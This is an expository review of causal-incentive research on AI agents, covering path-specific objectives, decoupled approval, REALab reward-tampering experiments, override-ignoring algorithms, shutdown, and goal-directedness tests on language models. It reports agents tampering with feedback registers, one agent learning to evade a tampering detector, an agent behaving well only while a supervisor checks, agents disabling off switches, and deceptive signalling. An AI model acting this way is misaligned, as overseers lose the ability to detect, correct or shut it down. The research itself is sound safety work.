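Farquhar and colleagues split the state of a Markov decision process at each step into a robust part Sₜ and a delicate part Zₜ. The action and both parts of the state can influence the reward and both parts of the next state. An action can therefore affect the reward through the robust state alone, or through a path that includes the delicate state, such as A₀ → Z₁ → S₂ → R₂.

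To remove the incentive, the designer deletes every arrow into the delicate state from the action or the robust state, from the present step onwards. If the designer deleted only the arrows from the action, the agent could still influence Z₂ through S₁. The arrows out of Z remain, including those from each Z to the next. No directed path then leads from the action to any later Z, so by the path test the agent has no instrumental control incentive on those later states.

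The calculation still needs a value for Z at each step. Farquhar and colleagues supply it using a definition from Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). A path-specific effect compares the outcome of an action a with the outcome of a reference action ā, which they call the default action, while letting the difference between the two spread only along the chosen arrows. For every other arrow, the calculation uses the value the variable would have had under ā. Farquhar and colleagues also assume the agent will follow some policy π at later steps, which leaves one decision to analyse.

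Write Z(ā) for the whole sequence of delicate states that would follow the default action. The agent scores each candidate action a by

U(a, Z(ā)),

the total reward from taking a and then following π, with the delicate states replaced by Z(ā). The full definition also subtracts the expected return of the default action, but that is the same for every candidate and doesn't change their order. An ordinary agent maximises U(a, Z(a)), in which the delicate states respond to the action.

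With a simulator, the calculation has three steps:

1. Run the default action and record the delicate states.
2. Run the candidate action from the same starting point with the same random inputs, overwriting the delicate state at each step with the recorded one.
3. Add up the rewards from the second run.

The recorded states feed into both the robust state and the reward, so the reward function doesn't have to be private, as it would for a TI-ignoring agent. If other programs can read the function, a path-specific agent predicts their response to the default version, so it expects no gain from rewriting the function.

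### Choosing the natural course

A designer still has to decide what the delicate state would have done by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate this.

A policy baseline simulates the delicate state under a hypothetical policy that the designer trusts. "Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives" considers this the most principled choice, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system. A state baseline instead uses a rule for how the delicate state tends to change, such as an assumption that people slowly grow fonder of their favourite topics. A fixed state assumes that the present value will last. This requires only a record of that value, and it works when the designer expects little change.

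Whichever method the designer uses, the estimate must not depend on anything the current action can influence, because that would restore the incentive. It should also not depend on the policy being trained, because then the standard convergence proofs for the learning algorithm would not apply.

An older proposal shows how the second kind of dependence can complicate the choice of action. In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016), Jessica Taylor formalised an idea of Chris Olah's for an agent that ignores one channel of influence, such as its shutdown button. In Taylor's example the agent can

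- shut down at once;
- press the button and then shut down;
- make 10 paperclips, after which it gets shut down with the button;
- destroy the button and make 9 paperclips.

If nobody presses the button, the agent earns 1 per paperclip. If somebody does, the agent earns 10 for shutting down at once, 5 for pressing the button and then shutting down, and nothing for the other two actions.

Taylor's rule fixes the probability that the button is pressed at the value that results from the agent's own choice. No single action is optimal under this rule. If the agent makes 10 paperclips, the button is pressed, so it should have shut down immediately. If it shuts down immediately, nobody presses the button, so it should have made paperclips. The only solution is to choose between these two actions at random, with equal probability.

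Choosing a default action in advance removes the circularity, but the agent's behaviour then depends heavily on the default. If the default is to shut down at once, the button counts as unpressed, and the agent makes 10 paperclips. If the default is to make 10 paperclips, the button counts as pressed, and the agent shuts down. The agent does not destroy the button in either case.

### Earlier proposals as special cases

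Several earlier designs differ mainly in what they treat as delicate and what natural course they assume for it. Current-reward-function optimization, for example, treats the reward function as Z and fixes it at its current value. Farquhar and colleagues also count decoupled approval and context swapping among these designs. Decoupled approval trains an agent on feedback about a separately sampled action. Context swapping, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike proposed in 2020, moves a population of learning systems to new environments at every step, so that a system seldom benefits from changes it has caused.

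| Proposal | Delicate state | Natural course | Restriction or difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current-reward-function optimization | Reward function | Fixed state | Assumes Z does not directly influence S |
| Counterfactual reward functions | Reward function | Policy baseline | Assumes Z does not directly influence S |
| Recommender trained on predicted clicks | Users' preferences | Fixed state | Needs a frozen model of the preferences |
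| Decoupled approval | Process that generates the reward | Policy baseline, using a second sample from the agent's own policy | Baseline changes as the agent learns |
| Context swapping | Not separated from the robust state | Similar to a policy baseline, from a fixed pool of environments | Reuses environments, so it only weakens the incentive |
| Taylor's rule | The ignored channel | Distribution produced by the agent's own choice | No robust state; mostly single decisions |

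All these methods remove or weaken an incentive to influence something, so they produce a safe agent only if that thing is stable. Farquhar and colleagues say the earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption.

### The barging example

The first experiment is small enough to work through by hand. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route is too slow and earns a small reward. The short route would earn a large one, but a person is standing on it beside a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

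| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges the person into the river, takes the short route and gets a reward of 10. To measure how bad this is, Farquhar and colleagues also score each agent with an "oracle" reward that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives the standard agent −1. In an environment this simple, the designer could train the agent on the oracle reward, but the method is meant for cases where nobody knows how to write one.

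The path-specific agent uses a fixed state, so it evaluates every plan as if the person will stay on the path. On that assumption, barging and then taking the short way is worth 0 and taking the long way is worth 1, so the agent takes the long way. It scores 1 on both the ordinary and the oracle reward.

The agent still responds to the person's position. At each step it treats that position as fixed at its current value, so if the person has fallen into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by making the agent act at random 10% of the time. It occasionally barged by accident and then took the opened path. Its average ordinary reward rose to 1.43 and its oracle reward fell to 0.9, which was still higher than the oracle reward of an agent that made the same accidental moves but never took the short way. In a comment on Taylor's post,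 a reader had asked for roughly this kind of agent, one that reacts to events in a channel without trying to influence the channel.

The result depends heavily on stability. If barging itself earned 0.5, the path-specific agent would barge, because that reward doesn't pass through the person's later position and so counts in full. The agent would then find the person in the river and take the short way, as the standard agent does.

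### The recommender simulation

The second experiment uses a simulated recommender system from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike. It has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type has a probability of clicking on each article type and a level of loyalty to the platform. At every step the simulation draws users at random, choosing loyal types more often, and a small neural network picks an article for each. The network gets a reward of 1 for each click, and the click makes that type of user more loyal. Users also become more interested in the types of article the network shows them.

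The networks learn by gradient descent for 2,000 steps across 20 environments. Every 10 steps, population-based training replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. When networks are ranked by the ordinary score, this gradually favours those that bring predictable users onto the platform and make their tastes even more predictable.

Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a platform may earn loyalty through good service but shouldn't try to shape tastes. They left the simulated users as they were and changed the score that decides which networks get copied. The fixed-state version calculates the score with the users' initial preferences. The policy baseline uses the preferences that users would have developed under random recommendations. The state baseline assumes that each user type's preference for its favourite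 kind of article grows slightly at every step.

Over 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed preference drift compared with ordinary training, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the other two. Accuracy barely fell. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, as it should have, because it was not marked as delicate. Each version added less than 15% to the training time. Context swapping seemed to help at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually made the networks more accurate, which increased the drift.

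However, preferences drifted under every method, and even under a policy that picked articles at random, because users in this simulation come to like whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, which speeds up the drift whether or not it has any incentive to change them. The experiment therefore supports the claim about incentives and is also an example of an unstable delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues could not say how much of the remaining drift was harmful, because they didn't know what desirable preferences would look like and so had no oracle reward for this environment.

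### Why experiments are not enough

In the simulation, the researchers knew the rule by which preferences change, so they could calculate what users would have liked under other recommendations. On a real platform they would have to estimate that rule, and when a decision has effects over several steps, experiments alone cannot determine what users would have liked.

Pearl noticed in 2001 that path-specific effects are much harder to identify than ordinary direct and indirect effects. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) found the exact condition for identifying them from experiments in models without hidden common causes. Experiments can determine the effect of X on Y along the permitted paths unless some variable W lies on a permitted path from X and has both a permitted path and a blocked path to Y. This condition is usually called the recanting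 witness criterion (*Path-specific Effects Based on Information Accounts of Causality*, 2021).

Avin and colleagues use the AIDS drug AZT to show that some path-specific effects cannot be calculated even from trial data. AZT can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and severe headaches, which they treat with painkillers. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through antibiotics, and the researcher wants to count only the direct effect. The calculation depends on whether a patient gets pneumonia with AZT and whether the same patient gets it without AZT, and no trial can observe both. The corresponding effect for painkillers can be calculated, because in this model headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

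In a decision process with delicate state, the robust state at the next step, S₁, has the same role as pneumonia, because it affects later rewards both directly and through the delicate state Z₂. In the recommender simulation, today's recommendations change users' loyalty, which determines who visits tomorrow. The objective should count the clicks from those visits but not the visits' effect on users' preferences. It therefore combines the visits that follow from one recommendation with the preferences that would have followed from another. This problem doesn't arise when a decision has effects over only one step, because the blocked and permitted paths then separate at the action.

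A simulator avoids this because its programmer can rerun an episode with the same random inputs. Outside a simulator, a designer must make assumptions about how outcomes under different actions are related. Carey cites later work by Carroll and colleagues, who found one set of assumptions under which a platform could infer users' hypothetical clicks from gradual shifts in their behaviour. Statisticians have also tried to define mediation without combining incompatible worlds. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) develops a theory whose claims future randomised trials could test. The theory remains closely tied to the older definitions except when there is a recanting witness, the case relevant here.

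Even if the designer estimates Z(ā) poorly, the agent cannot gain by changing the real delicate state, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. But a poor estimate may lead the agent to choose actions suited to circumstances that would never have arisen. An impact measure can sometimes avoid this problem. Carey notes that it can compare the distribution of a variable under two policies, and experiments can measure each distribution separately.

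### The stability objection

Armstrong and Gorman had given an example in which freezing a variable fails to stop the manipulation. A mobile game chooses opponents for new players and earns money from the weapons they buy. A player who loses to someone with a flashy, expensive mace may overrate the mace and buy one, although a cheaper longsword is just as good. To prevent this, the designer has the system predict purchases using the player's original ranking of the weapons.

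The same match also teaches the player how to fight with a mace. The new ranking and the new skill always appear together in the system's data, so the system cannot tell which one causes the purchase. The redesign works if the system attributes the purchase to the ranking. But attributing it to the skill fits the data equally well, and the system would then still predict that the player will buy the mace and keep choosing the same opponents. The system could only distinguish the two explanations by observing players with the new skill and the old ranking, and this setup has none.

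A commenter on the post suggested also treating the player's knowledge of the game as delicate. This would block the second route, but each additional variable treated as delicate leaves the system less able to maximise purchases.

Farquhar and colleagues treat this kind of correlation as one way stability can fail. Their example is a user who is most interested in the content that would radicalise them. A recommender with no incentive to change the user's views would still show that content. They call such effects incentivized side effects and leave them to future work, for which they think path-specific agents could be useful.

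They answer the objection by treating stability as a separate condition that designers have to check case by case. A single bad outcome of natural behaviour shows that a state is unstable, but they know of no general way to prove that a state is stable. They think it may be reasonable to assume stability for systems that a designer can isolate, such as the program that computes a reward, and for systems that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

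The argument is more convincing for an isolated program, since an agent doing an ordinary task has few ways to rewrite one by accident. For political preferences, it relies only on the hypothesis that most people can think critically when influences pull in many directions. The recommender simulation does not test that hypothesis, because its users become more interested in whatever they see.

The distinction between an incentive and a side effect also depends on how the designer models the agent. Carey describes a Q-learning system, which learns to estimate the total future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the designer treats the whole system as the agent and future reward as its utility, the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on the next state. If the designer treats only the component that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the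 effect on the next state is a side effect, even though the system and any harm it does are the same.

The method also requires a causal graph of the real system, and Carey later cited this requirement as one reason so few people had put incentive concepts into practice. Designers must be able to observe at least part of the delicate state, which is hard when it consists of someone's beliefs. They must also decide what should count as delicate, which Farquhar and colleagues regard as a complicated ethical choice.

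### Losing useful influence

Cutting a path removes the agent's reason to exert any influence along it, good or bad. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) examined this drawback in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, using two small games between a trained signaller and a target with a fixed policy.

In the first game, the signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It can defend or retreat. The target sees the signaller's action and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller earns 2 if the target does not attack, plus 1 for taking the action that suits its type, which is defending when strong and retreating when weak. The target attacks only if the signaller retreats, so a weak signaller earns 2 by defending to appear strong and 1 by retreating. Ordinary training produced this deception. When Sahbane and colleagues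 removed the arrow from the signaller's action to the target's decision, only the 1 for the suitable action remained, and the signaller learned to be honest.

In the second game, the signaller sees a number, 0, 1 or 2, and the target has to guess it from the signaller's report. The signaller gets a reward when the target guesses correctly. One time in ten, it can get a larger reward by making the target guess the next number instead. All of its reward depends on the target's guess, so once the objective cut the path through that guess, every policy was equally good. The signaller had no reason to lie or to report honestly, and it learned nothing.

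Sahbane and colleagues compared this with shielding, which adopts a new policy only if it passes a test for deception and otherwise keeps a policy already known to be safe. The shielded signaller learned the best honest policy in both games. Shielding requires a safe policy to start from and a working test for deception. The test in these experiments checked every possible setting of the game, which may be impractical for anything much larger.

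## Tests of the designs on trained agents

In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the rules let an agent tamper with its reward function by standing on a certain tile. This made the problem easy to analyse, but it didn't show what agents with neural networks would do in a world where they had to discover tampering for themselves. In November 2020, six DeepMind researchers published two papers on this question, one describing a simulated world they built and the other reporting on the agents they trained in it.

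### Feedback carried by movable objects

An ordinary simulator passes the reward to the learning program through a channel that nothing in the simulated world can affect, so even a very capable agent cannot tamper with it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) removed that channel and instead sent all feedback to the agent through registers, which are objects in the simulated world that store a number as a physical property.

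The main kind of register stores a number as the distance between two blocks along one axis. The supervisor's program writes a number by placing the second block relative to the first block's original position, and the agent's program reads it by measuring the current distance between the blocks. If the agent moves the second block, it corrupts only one reading, because the next write repositions that block. If it moves the first block, every later reading is wrong by the same amount.

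The agent sees this three-dimensional world in first person and earns reward by collecting apples. The researchers judge it by the true reward, which it never receives directly. They measure tampering as the difference between the number written to a register and the number read from it. The simulator's physics determines what corrupts the feedback, so nobody has to program a list of forbidden acts.

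Kumar and colleagues describe REALab as a unit test. An agent that tampers there should worry its designers, but one that passes may still tamper in the real world, where there are many more ways to do so. The tasks also don't require the agent to handle the registers, so an agent may never learn that the blocks move. In several experiments the researchers had to adjust how close the registers stood to the apples. REALab as built was also unsuitable for testing current-reward-function optimization, the best-known of the causal designs, because that design needs a whole reward function that the agent can query, and each register carries only one number.

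### Decoupled approval step by step

The design DeepMind did test there was decoupled approval, which builds on a 2014 proposal by the researcher Paul Christiano for agents that do whatever their supervisor would approve of. Approval is a score that already accounts for an action's long-term consequences, so the agent can be myopic, meaning that it picks the action with the highest expected approval at each step and ignores later feedback.

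Myopia alone does not remove the incentive to tamper, since an action may corrupt the very score that the agent is about to receive for it. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues broke that link with the following procedure:

1. The agent observes the state s.
2. It draws two actions independently from its current policy π: an action a to carry out and a query k to ask about.
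3. It carries out a, which leads to the next state s′.
4. The supervisor scores k. The agent receives δ(s, k) + c(s′), the true approval of k plus any corruption present in the new state.
5. The learning algorithm uses this score to make k more or less likely in future. It does not use the score to judge a.

An example in the paper's appendix shows the effect. The supervisor's approval is 1 for the desired action and 0 for a corrupting action, but taking the corrupting action adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives. An agent that asks about the action it takes receives 1 for the desired action and 10 for the corrupting one, so it learns to tamper. If the agent instead draws its query separately from its action, and takes the corrupting action with probability p, queries about the desired action return 1 + 10p on average and queries about the corrupting action return 10p, so the desired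 action scores 1 higher for any p.

The general proof for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters directly, takes one line. The expected update is

E[ (δ(s, k) + c(s′)) ∇ log π(k | s) ] = E[ δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s) ] + E[ c(s′) ] · E[ ∇ log π(k | s) ],

where ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction in which the parameters must move to make k more likely. The corruption term splits into two factors because s′ depends on a, and the agent drew a and k independently. The last factor is always zero, since the probabilities of all actions sum to one and cannot all rise together. What remains is the update the agent would have received from uncorrupted feedback.

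### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the corruption is additive and independent of the query, so in a given state it shifts every score by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues consider this assumption too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the score only for questions about themselves, as when an assistant persuades its user that flattery is good service. They suspect, but did not prove, that the method can tolerate such actions if the agent seldom tries them.

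The supervisor's approval must also be accurate. Decoupling makes this harder because the supervisor has to judge an action that the agent didn't take and whose results nobody will see.

The researchers encountered a further difficulty when they applied the idea to Q-learning. The policy changes during training, and when it favours the corrupting action, the agent asks about that action and takes it more often. Questions about tampering therefore tend to coincide with corrupted scores, although the questions do not cause the corruption. The researchers corrected for this by making larger updates for questions the agent was less likely to ask.

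They ran the two-action example 100 times with random starting values. With the correction, the agent preferred the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs, and it never did so when it asked about the action it took.

This result matters for the causal method as a whole because the path test assumes that the agent maximises its objective. In a one-step diagram, no path leads from the query to the corruption, so the test finds no incentive to corrupt feedback through the choice of query. Yet the uncorrected algorithm usually learned to tamper. The corrected and uncorrected versions receive the same feedback and differ only in how they use it. A designer therefore also has to check what the learning algorithm converges to.

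### Results in REALab

The main experiment used a task called Unlock Door. Small apples worth 1 each lie in a large room, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small apples first.

The researchers first trained an agent with a secure reward channel, then used its value estimates, rather than human feedback, as the approval scores for the other agents. These scores did not account for tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the written and observed feedback differed by more than 10 at any point.

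| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
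| Secure reward channel | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with the secure channel had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate is a reasonable measure of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

Myopic approval accounted for most of the improvement over standard training. Without decoupling, it cut tampering from 78% to 26% or 18%, depending on the algorithm. An agent trained this way gathered apples as intended and did not go out of its way to reach a register, but if its route took it next to one, it picked the register up or threw it. The comparison with the standard agent somewhat overstates the benefit of approval, because the approval scores came from a network that had already learned the task. Comparing each approval agent with its decoupled version is fairer, and on that measure decoupling cut tampering by 14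 percentage points with Q-learning and 12 with policy gradients. Decoupling also raised return by 0.3 with policy gradients, but this gain is too small to mean much because each figure averages only two training runs.

Penalizing an agent whenever the tampering detector fires is a more obvious remedy, but it can teach the agent to evade the detector. The detector caught every episode that contained tampering when tested on a standard agent it had not been trained on. The researchers then trained a new agent with the penalty. That agent learned to move back and forth between the two blocks, shifting each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

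Results on a second task, Seek-Avoid, gave less support for decoupling. The standard agent tampered in 68% of episodes. The approval agents tampered in only 1%, with or without decoupling, except for the decoupled Q-learning agent, which tampered in 3%. For this task the researchers had trained the source of the approval scores to avoid tampering. When the scores ignored tampering, the source itself often tampered, and so did the agents that learned from it. Decoupling protects the supervisor's judgement from corruption but cannot correct a judgement that already favours tampering.

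The researchers also generated 1,000 small random environments with 10 states and four actions each. The decoupled policy-gradient agent reached at least 80% of its supervisor's return in all of them, compared with 35% for the version without decoupling.

Each REALab agent trained for roughly 100 million steps and received a score at every step, which is far more feedback than people could give. Uesato and colleagues said they were studying what agents eventually learn, not how efficiently they learn it.

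### Algorithms that ignore being overridden

Decoupled approval changes how an agent collects feedback. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied settings in which something, such as a supervisor or a damaged motor, replaces the action that the agent's policy chose. They asked whether some standard algorithms already usefully ignore such replacements, without any change to their design.

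After every step, Q-learning and SARSA move their estimate of an action's future reward towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next step. They differ in which next action they use for that value:

- Q-learning uses the action with the highest estimate, even if a supervisor would block it.
- Virtual Sarsa uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy.
- Empirical Sarsa uses the action that really happens, after any override.

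The first two algorithms ignore overrides in their estimates. Langlois and Everitt proved that both converge to the policy that would be best if nobody ever intervened, provided that every action still occurs often enough in every state. Empirical Sarsa accounts for later overrides but not for one that applies to its current action. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and keep those that earn more, respond to every kind of override.

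The researchers built a small test of oversight. An agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of its choice. In either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, which reduces the agent's reward by 3.

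They also used two grid worlds from DeepMind's safety collection. In one, the agent can disable an off switch that might stop it. In the other, it can drink whisky for a small reward, after which most of its moves are random. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the oversight test, in which an honest agent would earn 1.8.

| Algorithm | Policy in the oversight test | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
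|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, exploits in both places | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, exploits in both places | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses simulation, exploits in both places | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, exploits only there | 2.7 | Yes | No |

Evolution strategies earned the most reward by learning to behave well only while the supervisor was checking. Q-learning earned the least, but it exploited the flaw openly, so the supervisor could see that the reward was wrong. In the grid worlds, the algorithms that leave the off switch alone also fail to protect themselves from damage.

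These results partly explain why Everitt and colleagues linked Q-learning with TI-ignoring agents and SARSA with TI-considering ones. A changed reward function does alter an agent's later actions much as an override does, but the resemblance covers only how the agent predicts its own behaviour. Ordinary Q-learning still learns from whatever reward it observes, and the standard agent in REALab, which used Q-learning, usually tampered.

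Policy-gradient methods, which laboratories mostly use for reinforcement learning on language models, do not fit this classification. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, REINFORCE, on a choice between three options worth 1, 0 and −1, in an environment that favoured whichever options the policy made least likely. Q-learning and both versions of SARSA settled on the best option and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies put most of their probability on the worst option and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its probability almost equally between the two better options and averaged −0.54. The researchers left an explanation to future work. All their experiments used tables of values or probabilities rather than neural networks.

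### Later attempts and untested cases

None of these studies trained a large network, involved language, or used a task that people wanted done for its own sake. Researchers built every opportunity to tamper into the environments and used programs as supervisors. Path-specific objectives were tested even less than decoupled approval. Besides the recommender simulation, Sahbane and colleagues tested them in signalling games that lasted a single step and could be solved without training an agent.

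The idea behind decoupled approval reached language models in a looser form. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared models trained on final answers with models trained on each step of a solution. It calls decoupling "a particularly pure version" of feedback on steps. The two groups had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 19.8% contained faulty reasoning for models trained only on answers, compared with 11.4% for models trained on steps. The experiment could not test for tampering, because a model solving a school maths problem has no supervisor to manipulate. The paper lists protection against tampering among the benefits that still need evidence. *MONA* (2025) combined myopic training with an overseer's approval, as the REALab agents without decoupling had done.

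A search of preprints, limited to a few queries, found no attempt to train a large language model with current-reward-function optimization, a path-specific objective or decoupled approval in its original form, though it could easily have missed one. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026), by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, is the closest later work it found. The paper applies the current-reward idea to ordinary deep reinforcement learning. They write that earlier work had not evaluated the idea in practice, which is fair apart from DeepMind's small demonstration with movable words.

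The method filters the experiences an agent learns from. When an experience brings a reward that the agent's reward model did not predict, the program makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the experience and one without it. It then runs both copies and scores their behaviour with the agent's current reward model and value estimates. If the copy trained with the experience scores worse, the program discards the experience.

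Opryshko and colleagues tested this in four grid worlds, including a version of rocks and diamonds, and on three simulated robots. One robot arm, for example, could collect a spurious bonus of 50 by holding still in a small region for 15 frames. Over 10 training runs per task, the ordinary algorithms learned to exploit such reward flaws, while the filtered agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. On the robot tasks, the filtered agents took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train.

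The filter had no effect unless the agent started with some experience that contained no reward hacking. Most of the tests also let the program score behaviour in the real simulator rather than in a model the agent had learned. In five of the seven tasks, freezing the reward model after the initial training, without the filter, worked as well as training on the true reward. The filter was needed where the frozen model contained errors.

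The method resembles a TI-considering agent and may share its resistance to correction. If a user corrected a mistaken reward function, the filter could reject the experiences that reflected the correction. The main experiments test whether the filter rejects bad rewards and accepts harmless ones, but not whether a user can still change the agent's goal.

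## How the research changed after 2021

New objectives of this kind became rare after 2022, but the researchers who had designed the early ones kept publishing. An April 2025 copy of the Causal Incentives Working Group's list of its papers has five for 2021, four for 2022, six for 2023 and two for 2024. The list omits *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which members of the group presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, so that year's total should be at least three. Tom Everitt and co-authors released at least three related papers in the first half of 2025 and another in June 2026.

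The table below sorts these papers by their main subject.

| Year | New agent objectives | Incentives, information and games | Agency, intention, deception, control and harm | Software and learning algorithms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| 2022 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 2023 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2025 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2026, to June | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

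Some papers fit more than one column. *Agent Incentives* counts here as theory, although it also redesigned the recommender's objective, and *Counterfactual Harm* (2022) is partly about how an agent should minimise harm.

A drop from one paper a year to none is weak evidence of decline, but the pattern is clearer when the work is dated by its first public version. *Tom Everitt*, dblp's bibliography of his papers, lists the reward-tampering designs under 2019, decoupled approval under 2020, the recommender redesign under 2021 and path-specific objectives under 2022. The group therefore released one new design a year for four years, and the papers counted here include none from 2023 to mid-2026. The exceptions, both outside this count, are MONA, a 2025 training method that its designers justified with an incentive diagram, and the filter that Opryshko and colleagues built on the current-reward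 idea.

The research also depended heavily on Everitt, an author of 15 of the 17 papers the group lists for 2021 to 2024. The notice for an August 2022 talk described Everitt as leading "a small team" at DeepMind and still listed incentive design and path-specific effects among the techniques for reducing AI risk (Everitt, 2022).

### From designing agents to describing them

The early designs assumed that the designer could draw the right diagram, which meant knowing which part of a system was the agent, what it was maximising and how it understood its surroundings. Much of the later theory examines those assumptions.

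*Discovering Agents* (2023) gives a causal definition of an agent and algorithms for finding agents in a system. The definition matters in cases like Carey's Q-learning example, where the result of the path test depends on what counts as the agent.

Carey and Everitt worked on shutdown in *Human Control* (2023), which became a chapter of Carey's thesis. An AI system might ignore a shutdown instruction, influence whether anyone gives it, or leave copies of itself running afterwards. They prove that an obedient, cautious system will not harm a vigilant overseer. Carey leaves open how to give a system an incentive to supply the information that a vigilant overseer needs, which is an incentive design problem much like the ones the group had worked on before 2022.

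Another series of papers concerns the agent's own model of the world. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must learn the causal structure of its environment if it is to perform well under a wide enough range of changes to that environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, David Abel and colleagues, extends the argument to agents that can pursue many different goals. One version of the result assumes that, for each goal ψ,

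P(the agent achieves ψ) ≥ (1 − δ) × (the highest probability of achieving ψ under any policy),

where both probabilities come from the agent's own world model and δ measures how far the agent falls short of acting on that model perfectly. An algorithm can then recover the model from the agent's behaviour with bounded error. The agent doesn't have to be optimal, even by its own beliefs.

These theorems are somewhat relevant to the older designs. Carey writes that if capable agents must contain causal models, designers might hope to use those models to shape the agents' incentives. But recovering a model is only a first step, and none of these papers trains an agent on an objective built from a recovered model.

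In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) derived bounds on what an observer can infer from behavioural data alone about how an agent will behave in a new environment, assuming that a world model guides the agent. An observer who has watched an agent behave well in one setting may therefore be unable to say what it will do in another, however much data they collect.

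### Intention and goal-directedness in language models

The group became interested in language models before it proposed its last new objective. Everitt co-authored *Alignment of Language Agents* in March 2021, a year before the preprint on path-specific objectives. The 2023 paper on deception, *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, included experiments with language models as well as reinforcement-learning agents.

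The 2024 paper by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues added a test for intention that requires only an agent's behaviour. The experimenter makes an outcome certain whatever the agent does, then checks whether the agent acts differently. An agent that was acting to bring about the outcome no longer has that reason to act. Ward and colleagues applied the test to language models, whose causal diagrams nobody knows. Carey describes the test as a behavioural counterpart of the instrumental control incentive and counts it among the few practical uses of incentive concepts.

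A year later, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal it has been given. A model can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't make full use of the ability it has, and ordinary benchmarks do not separate the two. The researchers defined goal-directedness as

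GD = (E[R] − E[R₀]) / (E[R*] − E[R₀]).

Here R is the model's actual score, R₀ is the score from acting at random, and R* is the score the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. A value of 1 means full goal-directedness, and 0 means the model did no better than chance.

The tests used simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 9-centimetre block, one measurement is typically off by about 0.9 centimetres, and the average of nine measurements by about 0.3.

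To estimate R*, the researchers first asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Suppose that, out of five blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 centimetres on average and the two tallest make one of 17.5. If a model measures well enough to average 17 centimetres but actually averages 16.5, it has gained 1.5 of a possible 2 centimetres over random choice, so its goal-directedness is 0.75. A model that measures poorly could still score 1 by doing as well as its measuring allows.

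In a second task, the model was given the block heights and had to plan two towers as equal in height as possible. In a third, it had to build those towers while the program replaced 20% of its actions with random ones and sometimes inserted an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The last task combined measuring, planning and building. Everitt and colleagues ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks.

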